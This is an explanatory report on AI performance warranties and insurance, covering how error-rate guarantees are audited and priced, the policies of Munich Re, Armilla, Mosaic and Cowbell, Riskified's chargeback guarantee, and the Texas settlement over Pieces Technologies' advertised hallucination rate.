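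A payout based on the audited error rate avoids this. The auditor compares the model's reading before any correction with the right answer, so dismissing the clerk doesn't increase the payout. Dismissing the clerk would save the buyer $5,000 but lose them $8,000.

The buyer could still make the model's task harder. If scanning invoices at a lower resolution raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, the chance of a payout in any month would rise from about 5% to 85%. The contract can set a minimum scan quality and require the buyer to keep the original documents. The auditor can then rescan any sampled invoice whose scan looks too poor and run the certified version of the model on the new scan.

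## What do insurer-backed AI performance guarantees cover, and how are they priced?

A vendor that backs its own warranty may run out of money if many buyers claim at once. An insurer can take over this risk for a premium. The vendor still gives the guarantee to the buyer, and the insurer reimburses the vendor for any payouts. The reinsurer Munich Re was the first to sell this kind of cover for AI, under the name aiSure. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure had few customers when it launched at the end of 2018, and that Munich Re set up a dedicated AI insurance team in 2021 as demand grew.

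### What aiSure covers

According to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, the company's first policy covered an anti-fraud model, and its first policy for a language model followed in 2019. The cover now takes three forms. Vendors can insure the guarantees they give to customers. Companies that use AI can insure their own losses from its errors, as a carmaker might for a model that inspects finished cars. Both can also insure against lawsuits, for example over discrimination. Munich Re's current product page, *aiSure*, describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses that add up.

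The published examples differ in what the insurer pays for:

| Model | What leads to a payment | What the customer or vendor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection (Munich Re's illustration) | The model catches less than 99% of fraudulent transactions | The losses incurred |
| TWAICE, which estimates the health of electric-car batteries | An estimate is off by more than 2% | Eight times what the customer paid |
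| Barker, which values luxury goods used as loan collateral | A valuation is wrong | The difference in value |
| MKIII, which predicts loan defaults for credit unions | Predictions are inaccurate | MKIII's resulting losses |

The battery and valuation guarantees pay for individual errors, while the fraud guarantee pays only if the model's error rate exceeds a limit. For example, if a model is guaranteed to catch 99% of fraudulent payments and misses 15 out of 1,000, the insurer has to pay. It is unclear from Munich Re's description whether it would pay for all 15 misses or only for the five beyond the ten allowed. Elsewhere, Munich Re describes a stricter guarantee that the model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with a payment for each miss.

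The size of the payment matters as much as the trigger. Carrier Management, which reported the battery example, takes "what they paid" to mean the price of the battery. On that reading, the payment for a $10,000 battery would be $80,000, and even a 1% chance of a bad estimate would cost the insurer an average of $800 per battery.

The loan model has the broadest cover of the four. Munich Re's *Case Study* from August 2025 describes cover for the losses MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions. According to the product page, this includes "calibration or data drift" and shifts in borrower behaviour. The policy therefore appears to cover both covariate shift and concept shift, which a guarantee computed from past loans cannot cover. The insurer must have some other basis for accepting that risk.

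### From an error rate to a premium

Munich Re first examines how the vendor built the model and plans to monitor and update it, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, lists stress tests and variation in performance over time and between subsets of the data as part of the assessment. The slides describe the insured risk as "errors above expectation", so the vendor remains responsible for the model's ordinary errors. The premium depends on the quality and stability of the model, but Munich Re does not publish a formula or a price list.

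The invoice warranty shows why stability matters. Suppose it pays $10,000 in any month when the auditor finds at least 16 errors in 500 invoices. If the insurer knew that the true error rate was 2%, the chance of a payout would be 4.7% and the expected cost $470 a month. But the insurer has seen only a test. Suppose it puts an 80% chance on a true rate of 2%, a 15% chance on 3% and a 5% chance on 4%. The chance of a payout is then

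0.80 × 4.7% + 0.15 × 43% + 0.05 × 85% ≈ 14.5%

and the expected cost is about $1,450 a month. Most of that cost comes from the one-in-five chance that the model is worse than it looked. A vendor that tests on more invoices can lower its premium without improving the model, provided that the larger test confirms the 2%.

### Inverse conformal prediction

In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) at Munich Re and the University of Oxford present a way to estimate such risks. The user chooses a range, such as "within two percentage points of the model's estimate", and the method returns the probability that the truth lies outside it. Ordinary conformal prediction does the reverse, starting with an allowed error level and returning a range of answers.

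The method looks for the widest conformal range that fits inside the chosen one. The miss rate of that narrower range is a safe estimate for the chosen range, which can only miss less often. With a fixed tolerance and exchangeable data, this reduces to a simple count:

estimated failure probability = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the number in which the model's error exceeded the tolerance. If a laboratory checks 999 batteries and nine estimates are too far off, the result is 10/1,000, or 1%. If none are, it is 0.1%, which at $80,000 per failure still implies an expected cost of $80 per battery. The shortened formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the 1 that the main definition adds to k. It would give a failure probability of zero after a clean test, which is not conservative.

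When a promise's tolerance varies from case to case, as in "within 10% of the sale price", the method computes a failure probability for each input in a second set and averages them. These inputs need no labels, so the set can be large and recent.

Singh and colleagues prove that, on average over calibration sets and inputs, the estimate is at least as high as the true failure probability. For the invoice reader's 20 errors in 1,000, the formula gives 21/1,001, or 2.1%, while the exact binomial bound is 2.9%. Because the result holds on average, the lower figure is better suited to pricing a large portfolio than to setting the trigger threshold for one model.

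The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they could closely approximate the true failure probability. The model predicted a number that averaged about 85, and a prediction failed if it was off by more than 10. They used four types of model and data sets of 100 to 1,000 cases, each split at random 100 times. In every setting, the average estimate of the failure probability was higher than the true value. Estimates from split conformal prediction varied more between splits than those from two methods that reuse the training data for calibration.

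Singh and colleagues then made some inputs more common in testing than in training, increasing this shift in steps from none to strong. When the shift was mild, all versions of the method remained conservative and accurate. As it grew, the unweighted versions understated the risk, and only those that reweighted the calibration cases stayed conservative on average. But the weighted estimates varied widely under strong shift, partly because the shifted test sets varied. The simulation supplied the exact weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. They left abrupt shifts, such as those in financial markets, to future work.

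*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to models that choose between categories. The team, from Stanford, Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, compared a conformal method with techniques that correct a model's own probabilities, and reported that the conformal method gave "reasonable results for a variety of use-cases".

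Munich Re links both papers in its FAQ, where it also says it has developed methods to price model performance risk automatically and in real time. This shows that the company takes the methods seriously, but not that it has used them to price any policy. Even if it has, the failure probability would determine only part of the premium, because the insurer also has to allow for the size of losses, future shifts and the chance that many policies pay out at once.

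### Munich Re's terms for generative AI

In *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re explains what it would need to insure a language model against false or harmful output. The vendor must evaluate the model on a single specified task and define the input space, for example by restricting question topics and input format. The parties must clearly define what counts as a hallucination. The tests should cover the whole input space or a representative sample of it. The insurer pays if the model misses the agreed performance threshold and damage occurs.

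These conditions make an open-ended system much more like the invoice reader. A general office assistant would probably not qualify, but an assistant that only answers questions about invoices might.

Munich Re sets stricter terms for vendors that build on a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that another company maintains. It requires higher standards of continuous monitoring, and lists three changes it can make to a policy:

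- It can pause the guarantee or the policy when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model.
- It can move the guaranteed threshold "to keep the risks constant".
- It can change the fee to match the risk.

Suppose the invoice reader runs on such a model, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 4%. Under the original terms, the monthly chance of a $10,000 payout rises from 4.7% to 85%. If the insurer pauses the policy, the chance falls to zero. To keep the risk roughly constant, the insurer would have to raise the error limit from 3% to about 5.4%. The chance of a payout would then be 4.9%, but the buyer would get twice as many errors as before the update. If the insurer changes only the premium, the buyer keeps its protection, but the expected payout rises to $8,500 a month. The vendor would have to pay at least that much in premiums, most of which would be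 paid back out as claims.

The buyer would still be covered if the insurer's original assessment was too optimistic, or if the model declined for reasons unrelated to the foundation model. If an update to the foundation model caused the decline, the buyer would be covered until someone noticed it. Better monitoring shortens this period, and since the insurer may also act on an *expected* decline, it could pause cover before performance drops.

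This is understandable from the insurer's side, but Chauvin and colleagues' tracking of commercial endpoints suggests that model changes are common. A buyer that wants cover to continue through bad periods could ask for 60 days' notice of any pause or new threshold, a cap on fee increases, and the right to cancel with a refund. The vendor also needs its guarantee to match its policy, because if the insurer pauses the policy while the vendor's promise to the buyer continues, the vendor has to pay for any months of poor performance itself.

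### Armilla's warranty and liability policy

Armilla sells a performance warranty for vendors and a separate liability policy for vendors and users. The warranty pays if a product misses contractual targets such as accuracy or bias. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as its backers. The warranty is also sold for generative AI. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* lists examples including a contract-review tool, a legal chatbot with "minimal hallucinations" and a bank's assistant that resists attempts to bypass its safety rules.

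The clearest figures on price come from One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024). The premium is 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price, and the warranty pays at most the model's annual cost. An assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000, though a vendor pays for it only once if several customers buy the same model. One80's guide from the same year gives a cap of $1 million per contract.

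For a model that costs $100,000 a year, the premium is therefore $3,000 to $5,000 and the maximum payment is $100,000. If every claim used the full limit, the premiums would cover at most one claim a year for every 20 to 33 contracts, before expenses. The invoice warranty, with its monthly audits, has a 44% chance of at least one payout in a year even if the model is better than promised. Armilla could not offer a full payout on such a trigger at these prices. The premium makes sense only if the threshold leaves a wide margin, if most payments are small, or if vendors usually fix the problem during the repair period before any claim.

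The limit also means the invoice buyer can recover at most the annual price of the software, even though a misread bank account could cost them several times that much.

The term sheet's coverage section promises that the vendor's services will meet the metrics in the assessment, but its list of exclusions ends with a statement that Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its own verification services. If that statement prevails, a buyer might have to show that Armilla's assessment was wrong, and not only that the model later performed badly. The sheet is a sample and its terms can change, so a buyer would have to check the actual contract.

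Armilla's liability policy, launched at Lloyd's in 2025, covers legal fees and damages when an AI tool harms a customer or another third party. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article republished by Armilla, the policy pays only if the insurer judges that the tool has performed below initial expectations, so a single mistake is not enough. The company's example is a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first but now does so only 85% of the time.

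A fall that large is easy to prove. An auditor using an e-process to bet against a 5% error limit would need about 43 labelled answers on average if the true error rate were 15%, but about 800 if it were 7%. The article does not specify how far performance has to fall and leaves that judgement to the insurer, which has a financial interest in the answer. A numerical threshold and an independent audit would give the buyer a firmer promise.

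In November 2025, Armilla AI announced a warranty on MKIII's loan model. Three months earlier, Munich Re had described the same model as insured. Neither company has explained how the two covers relate. They could apply to different contracts, or one could have replaced the other.

### Newer policies

Mosaic began to offer cover with Munich Re's aiSure in February 2026. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) gives the initial limit as 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes the policy's triggers as automatic and "parametric-style". A parametric policy pays when a measured quantity, such as wind speed in some storm policies, crosses an agreed threshold. This suits a performance warranty because the parties can settle a claim from the audit result.

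Underwriters at Mosaic require historical data that compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, The Royal Gazette reported in March 2026. This requirement favours models whose outcomes become known anyway over new language-model products, which have no such history. One of Mosaic's examples is a property valuation model guaranteed to be within 10% of the final sale price, where every sale shows how accurate the valuation was.

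A limit of 15 million would be large for the invoice vendor. If it had 100 buyers and its error rate rose to 4%, it would owe about $850,000 a month, so the cover would last almost a year and a half.

Cowbell, an American insurer, launched a different kind of policy in November 2026, for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that count as an "AI Incident", including inaccurate output, actions without the required approval, model drift and adversarial manipulation. Drift and manipulation are largely what the terms in One80's sheet exclude. In one of Cowbell's scenarios, which is close to the invoice agent, an AI system that handles supplier bills misreads their approval status and pays some of them twice, and a supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money.

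An incident that causes a loss triggers this policy. The description gives no promised error rate or minimum amount of drift, so the policy is not a performance warranty. An invoice reader that meets a promised error rate of 3% can still make 300 errors in 10,000 invoices, and some may cost money. The deductible and the policy's definition of "inaccurate" will therefore determine how many ordinary errors the insurer pays for.

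Cowbell's underwriters assess how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority it gives them and how it governs their use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends this kind of pricing, in which premiums reflect a system's features even when nobody can measure exactly how much each one adds to expected losses. It also proposes discounts for better safeguards, and notes that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. If an agent can make payments, an insurer may learn more about the likely losses from knowing that a person must approve large ones than from the agent's error rate on a test. But a premium based on such features comes with no statistical guarantee, so insurers have to use claims data to judge whether it was right.

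### What insurers exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. Of the 1,430 combinations, insurers publicly claim to cover 243 and exclude 91. Another 127 are "silent", meaning an older policy neither clearly includes nor excludes the loss. For the remaining 969, the product is irrelevant or the insurer has taken no public position.

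These figures describe public claims, not policy wording. If a product page names hallucination as a covered risk, Leung and colleagues count it as covered, whatever the contract provides, so they call their count of covered threats an upper bound. The exclusions in One80's term sheet show that the gap between public claims and actual coverage can be large.

By this count, aiSure covers 12 of the 55 threats, while the liability policy from AIUC, a newer specialist, covers 44. The invoice buyer mainly needs cover for a high error rate, so a policy that covers more threats is not necessarily better for that buyer. The broadest exclusion, from the American insurer W. R. Berkley, removes cover for 39 threats.

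Most insurers do not state whether their policies cover AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises a study in which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, read insurers' regulatory filings. They found that this silence leaves open the possibility of cover but makes disputes more likely. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional clauses that exclude injury and damage from generative AI, though RAND has no data on how many use them. Even a policy that covers AI may cover very little. A broker quoted in the Financial Times article gave the example of a general technology policy with a $5 million limit but only $25,000 for AI.

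### One foundation model, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 100 invoice vendors, each with an independent 4.7% chance of a payout in any month, it can expect about five payouts a month and will see more than ten in fewer than one month in 100.

Now suppose 60 of the vendors use the same foundation model, and an update raises all their error rates from 2% to 4%. The insurer can expect about 53 payouts that month. If this happened for one month every ten years, it would add less than a tenth to the average cost of claims. But the insurer would need enough capital to cover a month with more than ten times the usual payouts, and would have to charge for holding it.

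Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new problem in AI insurance, and found no public product that covers it across many policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause correlated losses. An insurer could limit its exposure to each provider. If no more than 20 of its 100 vendors used the updated model, it would face about 21 payouts instead of 53. This works only if there are enough good providers.

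Munich Re limits its possible loss on each guarantee and receives regular reports, which can reveal a cluster of failures early. Its right to pause cover is a much stronger protection, because it can apply to all 60 vendors at once. Pausing lets the insurer avoid the worst month's losses, which the vendors and their buyers bear instead. Leung and colleagues also discuss bonds that would pass such losses to investors, but nobody has agreed on an event that would trigger them. Possible triggers, such as a provider's outage or a withdrawn update, may have little to do with how much policyholders lose.

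Losses can also be correlated when a single event makes many models wrong, even if they share no foundation model. In Lee's study of the COVID-19 pandemic, three of eight supply-chain models failed almost completely over the same period, with no common foundation model. A recession could likewise make loan models wrong at many credit unions at once. Leung and colleagues therefore seem too generous in rating model drift as insurable on all six of their criteria, including independence of losses.

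### Claims and payouts

aiSure, Armilla's warranty and Mosaic's policy appear to have no published payouts. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover has claims experience behind it, but the newspaper gave no figures. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI products they studied has a published record of how its losses developed, although aiSure has existed since 2018.

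Wider claims data do not fill the gap. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) reports Allianz's finding that confirmed AI losses remain relatively low but that most insurers cannot yet track them. Many AI losses are recorded in other categories, such as cyber or product liability. Leung and colleagues also matched their threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, but none of the incidents involved it. This probably reflects how incidents are recorded more than how often drift occurs, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news.

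Without claims data, outsiders cannot check whether premiums are fair or whether insurers pay when models fail. Even a record with no claims would prove little at first. After 100 one-year contracts without a claim, the rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 3% a year on the chance of a claim, the lower end of the premium range in One80's term sheet. This assumes the contracts are independent, and if most of the products ran on the same foundation model in a year when it had no bad update, the 100 contracts would be much weaker evidence about the next year.

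## What happened when vendors guaranteed results or advertised error rates themselves?

Insurers that cover AI performance have published no record of their payouts. Some vendors carry the risk themselves, and one of them, the Israeli company Riskified, has to disclose its losses because its shares trade in New York. Riskified uses a model to decide whether online shops should accept an order, and repays the shop if an approved order proves fraudulent. Its *Form 20-F*, the 2025 annual report to the American securities regulator, gives the cost of this guarantee for three years.

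### How a chargeback guarantee works

If a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank agrees, the bank takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. The shop has often shipped the goods by then, so it loses the value of the order. Under the guarantee, Riskified bears that loss if it approved the order and the chargeback was for fraud.

The shop pays Riskified a percentage of the value of the orders Riskified approves. The shop can usually claim for up to six months after an approval, and must report a chargeback within five days of learning about it. Riskified then deducts the amount of the lost sale, which is far more than its fee for the order, from future invoices.

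Riskified pays for every covered error, whereas the invoice warranty pays only above a trigger threshold. Nobody has to audit a random sample, because the bank has already ruled on each case and the shop has a good reason to report it. The bank's ruling can be wrong, since some customers dispute orders they placed themselves, and Riskified warns that it may have to repay these too. Riskified can contest a chargeback, but otherwise the bank's ruling serves as the correct label.

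The contracts also set a minimum approval rate. Without one, Riskified could avoid nearly all losses by approving only the safest orders, just as an invoice reader can lower its error rate by referring hard cases to a clerk.

The shop still bears the cost of good orders that the model declines. These mistakes don't show up as chargebacks, so the minimum approval rate is the shop's main protection against them. The core guarantee also excludes disputes unrelated to fraud, although Riskified lists cover for some of these among its newer products.

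### Three years of payouts

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of orders reviewed | $123.1 billion | $141.2 billion | $155.1 billion |
| Revenue | $297.6 million | $327.5 million | $344.6 million |
| Part of revenue attributed to the guarantee | $130.3 million | $139.3 million | $142.4 million |
| Chargebacks paid, net of those successfully contested | $121.8 million | $131.7 million | $143.2 million |
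| Chargebacks as a share of revenue | 41% | 40% | 42% |
| Net loss | $59.0 million | $34.9 million | $27.6 million |

Chargebacks cost Riskified between 9 and 10 cents for every $100 of orders it reviewed. The rate for approved orders must be somewhat higher, because the $100 includes orders it declined.

The third row is an accounting estimate. Riskified works out what it would have to pay another company to take over the guarantee, and counts that part of its fees as guarantee revenue. This revenue exceeded chargebacks by about $8 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and fell $0.8 million short in 2025. The comparison is rough because Riskified spreads guarantee revenue over the six months after each order, but it suggests that guarantee revenue roughly covers chargebacks and that the margin comes from the fees for reviewing orders.

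Riskified's guarantee looks sustainable on its 2025 figures, although the company has never made an annual profit. Chargebacks are its largest direct cost, but it kept 52% of its revenue after paying all its direct costs. It spent more than that on research, sales and administration.

The 2025 accounts also show how much a change in the data can cost. Riskified's chargebacks rose from 40% of revenue in 2024 to 42% in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to new merchants. If they had stayed at the 2024 share of revenue, they would have been about $4.6 million lower. Revenue from money transfers and payments grew by 93% in 2025. Riskified reports that its ratio of chargebacks to billings sometimes worsens for several quarters after it takes on large merchants in a new industry or region, until its models have enough data.

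More fraud can also bring in more customers. In August, Riskified (2026) reported its strongest revenue growth in over four years and attributed it partly to "increasingly complex fraud".

### Declining the next order

Riskified's data and models keep changing, because fraudsters change their methods and Riskified retrains its models. It can still offer its guarantee mainly because it takes on risk one order at a time, and can stop approving a type of order as soon as it looks dangerous. The invoice vendor, by contrast, promises an error rate for months ahead.

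Suppose a shop submits 100,000 orders a month, worth $150 each. The vendor approves 97,000 of them and charges 0.25% of their value, about $36,400. If one approved order in 1,000 is fraudulent, the vendor repays 97 orders, or about $14,600. That is 40% of the fee, close to Riskified's actual ratio.

Fraudsters then find a gap in the model and get another 200 orders a month approved. These cost the vendor $30,000 a month, so its repayments exceed its fee. When the chargebacks arrive, the vendor finds that the fraudulent orders belong to a recognisable group of 1,500 orders. It declines the whole group, and the extra losses stop. If the vendor took two months to find the gap, the attack cost it $60,000, or nearly three months of its usual surplus of fees over chargebacks.

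This solution may be worse for the shop, because the group also contained 1,300 honest orders worth $195,000. At a profit margin of 20%, the shop loses $39,000 a month, while the vendor saves $30,000 and gives up only about $560 in fees. The approval rate falls to about 95.5%, which a minimum of 95% would allow but a minimum of 96% would not.

Riskified describes the same approach in its filing. It adjusts approval rates in real time, lowering them when orders look riskier and raising them when they look safer. More than 90% of its chargebacks arise within 90 days of the order, so it learns about most mistakes quickly. A lender whose bad loans took two years to default would approve many more of them before noticing a problem.

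Raising prices is a slower defence than changing approvals, which Riskified can do within minutes. It sets each merchant's fee when the contract begins, based on factors such as past fraud, industry, region and the approval rate it has promised, and may have to wait for a renewal to change it. Riskified acknowledges that contract terms and merchants' bargaining power often prevent it from passing on higher costs.

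Riskified also spreads its losses over hundreds of merchants and millions of orders, and reports that large fraud attacks usually affect only one merchant or industry. But its three largest merchants provided 25% of its revenue in 2025, so an attack on one of them could cause significant losses. A recession could affect all its merchants at once, and the company warns that its models have had little testing in one. At the end of 2025 it had $298 million in cash, deposits and short-term investments, enough to pay about two years of chargebacks at the current rate.

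### How much of this rests on a theorem?

Riskified values its guarantee much as an insurer would. Its estimate starts with the most influential input, past chargebacks as a percentage of billings. It then adds a risk premium, based partly on insurers' profit margins, and discounts for the time until payment. None of these inputs is a distribution-free bound. Riskified assumes that the next six months will resemble the recent past, and relies on its control over approvals to limit the damage if they don't.

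The law of large numbers does help Riskified. The average order it approves is worth less than $200. At $200 each, its 2025 chargebacks would number about 716,000. If they were independent, chance alone would typically move the annual total by only about 0.1%. Even if they arrived in linked batches of 1,000, the figure would be about 4%. The invoice vendor, with 500 audited invoices a month, is far more exposed to chance. But large numbers don't protect Riskified if fraud rises everywhere at once.

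Adaptive conformal inference is the closest theoretical match to what Riskified does, as it also adjusts to be more conservative after each miss. Its long-run guarantee depends on having a safe option, such as listing all 200 suppliers. For a fraud model, that option is declining every order, which a minimum approval rate rules out. The standard method also requires each case's result before the next case arrives, but a chargeback can take months. The theorem helps explain why quick adjustment works, but it wouldn't guarantee a particular level of loss under a contract like Riskified's.

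The invoice vendor would struggle to sell a guarantee like Riskified's that paid for every error. Suppose its model misreads 2% of invoices and each error costs the buyer $500. The vendor would have to charge at least $10 per invoice to cover its payouts, while a clerk who earns $30 an hour and needs one minute per invoice could check each one for 50 cents. Riskified can sell its guarantee because fraud is rare among the orders it approves, and because a shop can't easily find the remaining fraud by checking more carefully. The invoice buyer would also have to notice each misreading itself, since no bank would report it.

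### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a language-model product that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said an investigation by his office had found this and similar metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data in real time.

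Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

The settlement runs for five years, although Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one year on request. Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) reports that it includes no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces may not make false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable risks, the product's limitations and the type of data and models behind it. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it,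 or have it independently audited, although Privacy World presents the audit as compulsory.

The rate is hard to interpret without that explanation. The attorney general's press release gives it as "<1 per 100,000" without specifying the unit. If the unit is a summary, a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries should expect at most about one severe error. If the unit is a single statement and each summary contains 20, up to one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. The company would also need a written rule for which errors count as severe. An invented allergy and a wrong admission date are both errors, but only the invented allergy is likely to change a patient's treatment.

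Even with clear definitions, the rule of 3 implies that Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support its claim. If a clinician took ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's work. If the clinicians missed half of the severe errors, Pieces would have to check 600,000 summaries with the same result.

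Pieces has produced enough summaries for such a test. It had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate applies to summaries, 5.4 million of them would contain at most about 54 severe errors. But people would have to find those errors before the summaries could serve as a test.

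Suppose hospitals had reported ten severe errors in those 5.4 million summaries, or 1 in 540,000, which is well within the advertised limit. If staff noticed and reported only one severe error in twenty, the true number would be 200, or 1 in 27,000, nearly four times the limit. Few complaints may only mean that busy doctors don't check summaries against the full record.

An automatic checker doesn't remove the problem either. It could flag the most suspicious 1% of summaries for clinicians to review, which would find some errors without much work. But to prove that the error rate in the other 99% is below 1 in 100,000, the vendor would again have to check about 300,000 of them and find no errors.

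A more modest claim would have been much easier to support. If clinicians check 3,000 random summaries and find no severe errors, the company can state with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit is a hundred times the advertised rate, but a hospital could use it to decide how carefully its staff should read each summary.

### When does a stated error rate become a legal promise?

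American law treats an error rate in an advertisement as a factual claim that has to be true. The Texas attorney general acted against the vendor Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law even though Pieces sold to hospitals rather than the public, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes. Actions like this one and the FTC's order against Workado can stop or punish a misleading claim, but they don't give the buyer an agreed payment.

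A buyer may have a claim of its own under contract law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about a product creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". "Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries" is specific enough to count as a factual statement, while "highly accurate" might be treated as sales talk.

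Such a claim is still much weaker than the invoice warranty. The Code covers goods, and it is often unclear whether it applies to software that customers use over the internet. The written contract may also state that it replaces everything the seller said earlier. If the buyer gets past both obstacles, it still has to prove the breach and its losses.

The wording of the claim also matters, because "The model misread 20 of 1,000 test invoices" remains true however badly the model performs later, whereas "The model misreads at most 3% of invoices" describes the product itself. Even with the second wording, the Code generally treats a breach as occurring on delivery, unless the warranty explicitly extends to future performance. A buyer may therefore have no claim if the model's error rate rises in the eighth month because the buyer's suppliers have changed. To cover data shift, the vendor has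 to promise a rate for a stated period of use, as the invoice warranty does.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no minimum accuracy figure and doesn't entitle buyers to a fixed payment if accuracy falls below the declared level, but regulators and buyers can test the system against that level.

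The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include models that score people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. An ordinary invoice reader probably isn't high-risk either. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so a vendor has to check which date is in force.
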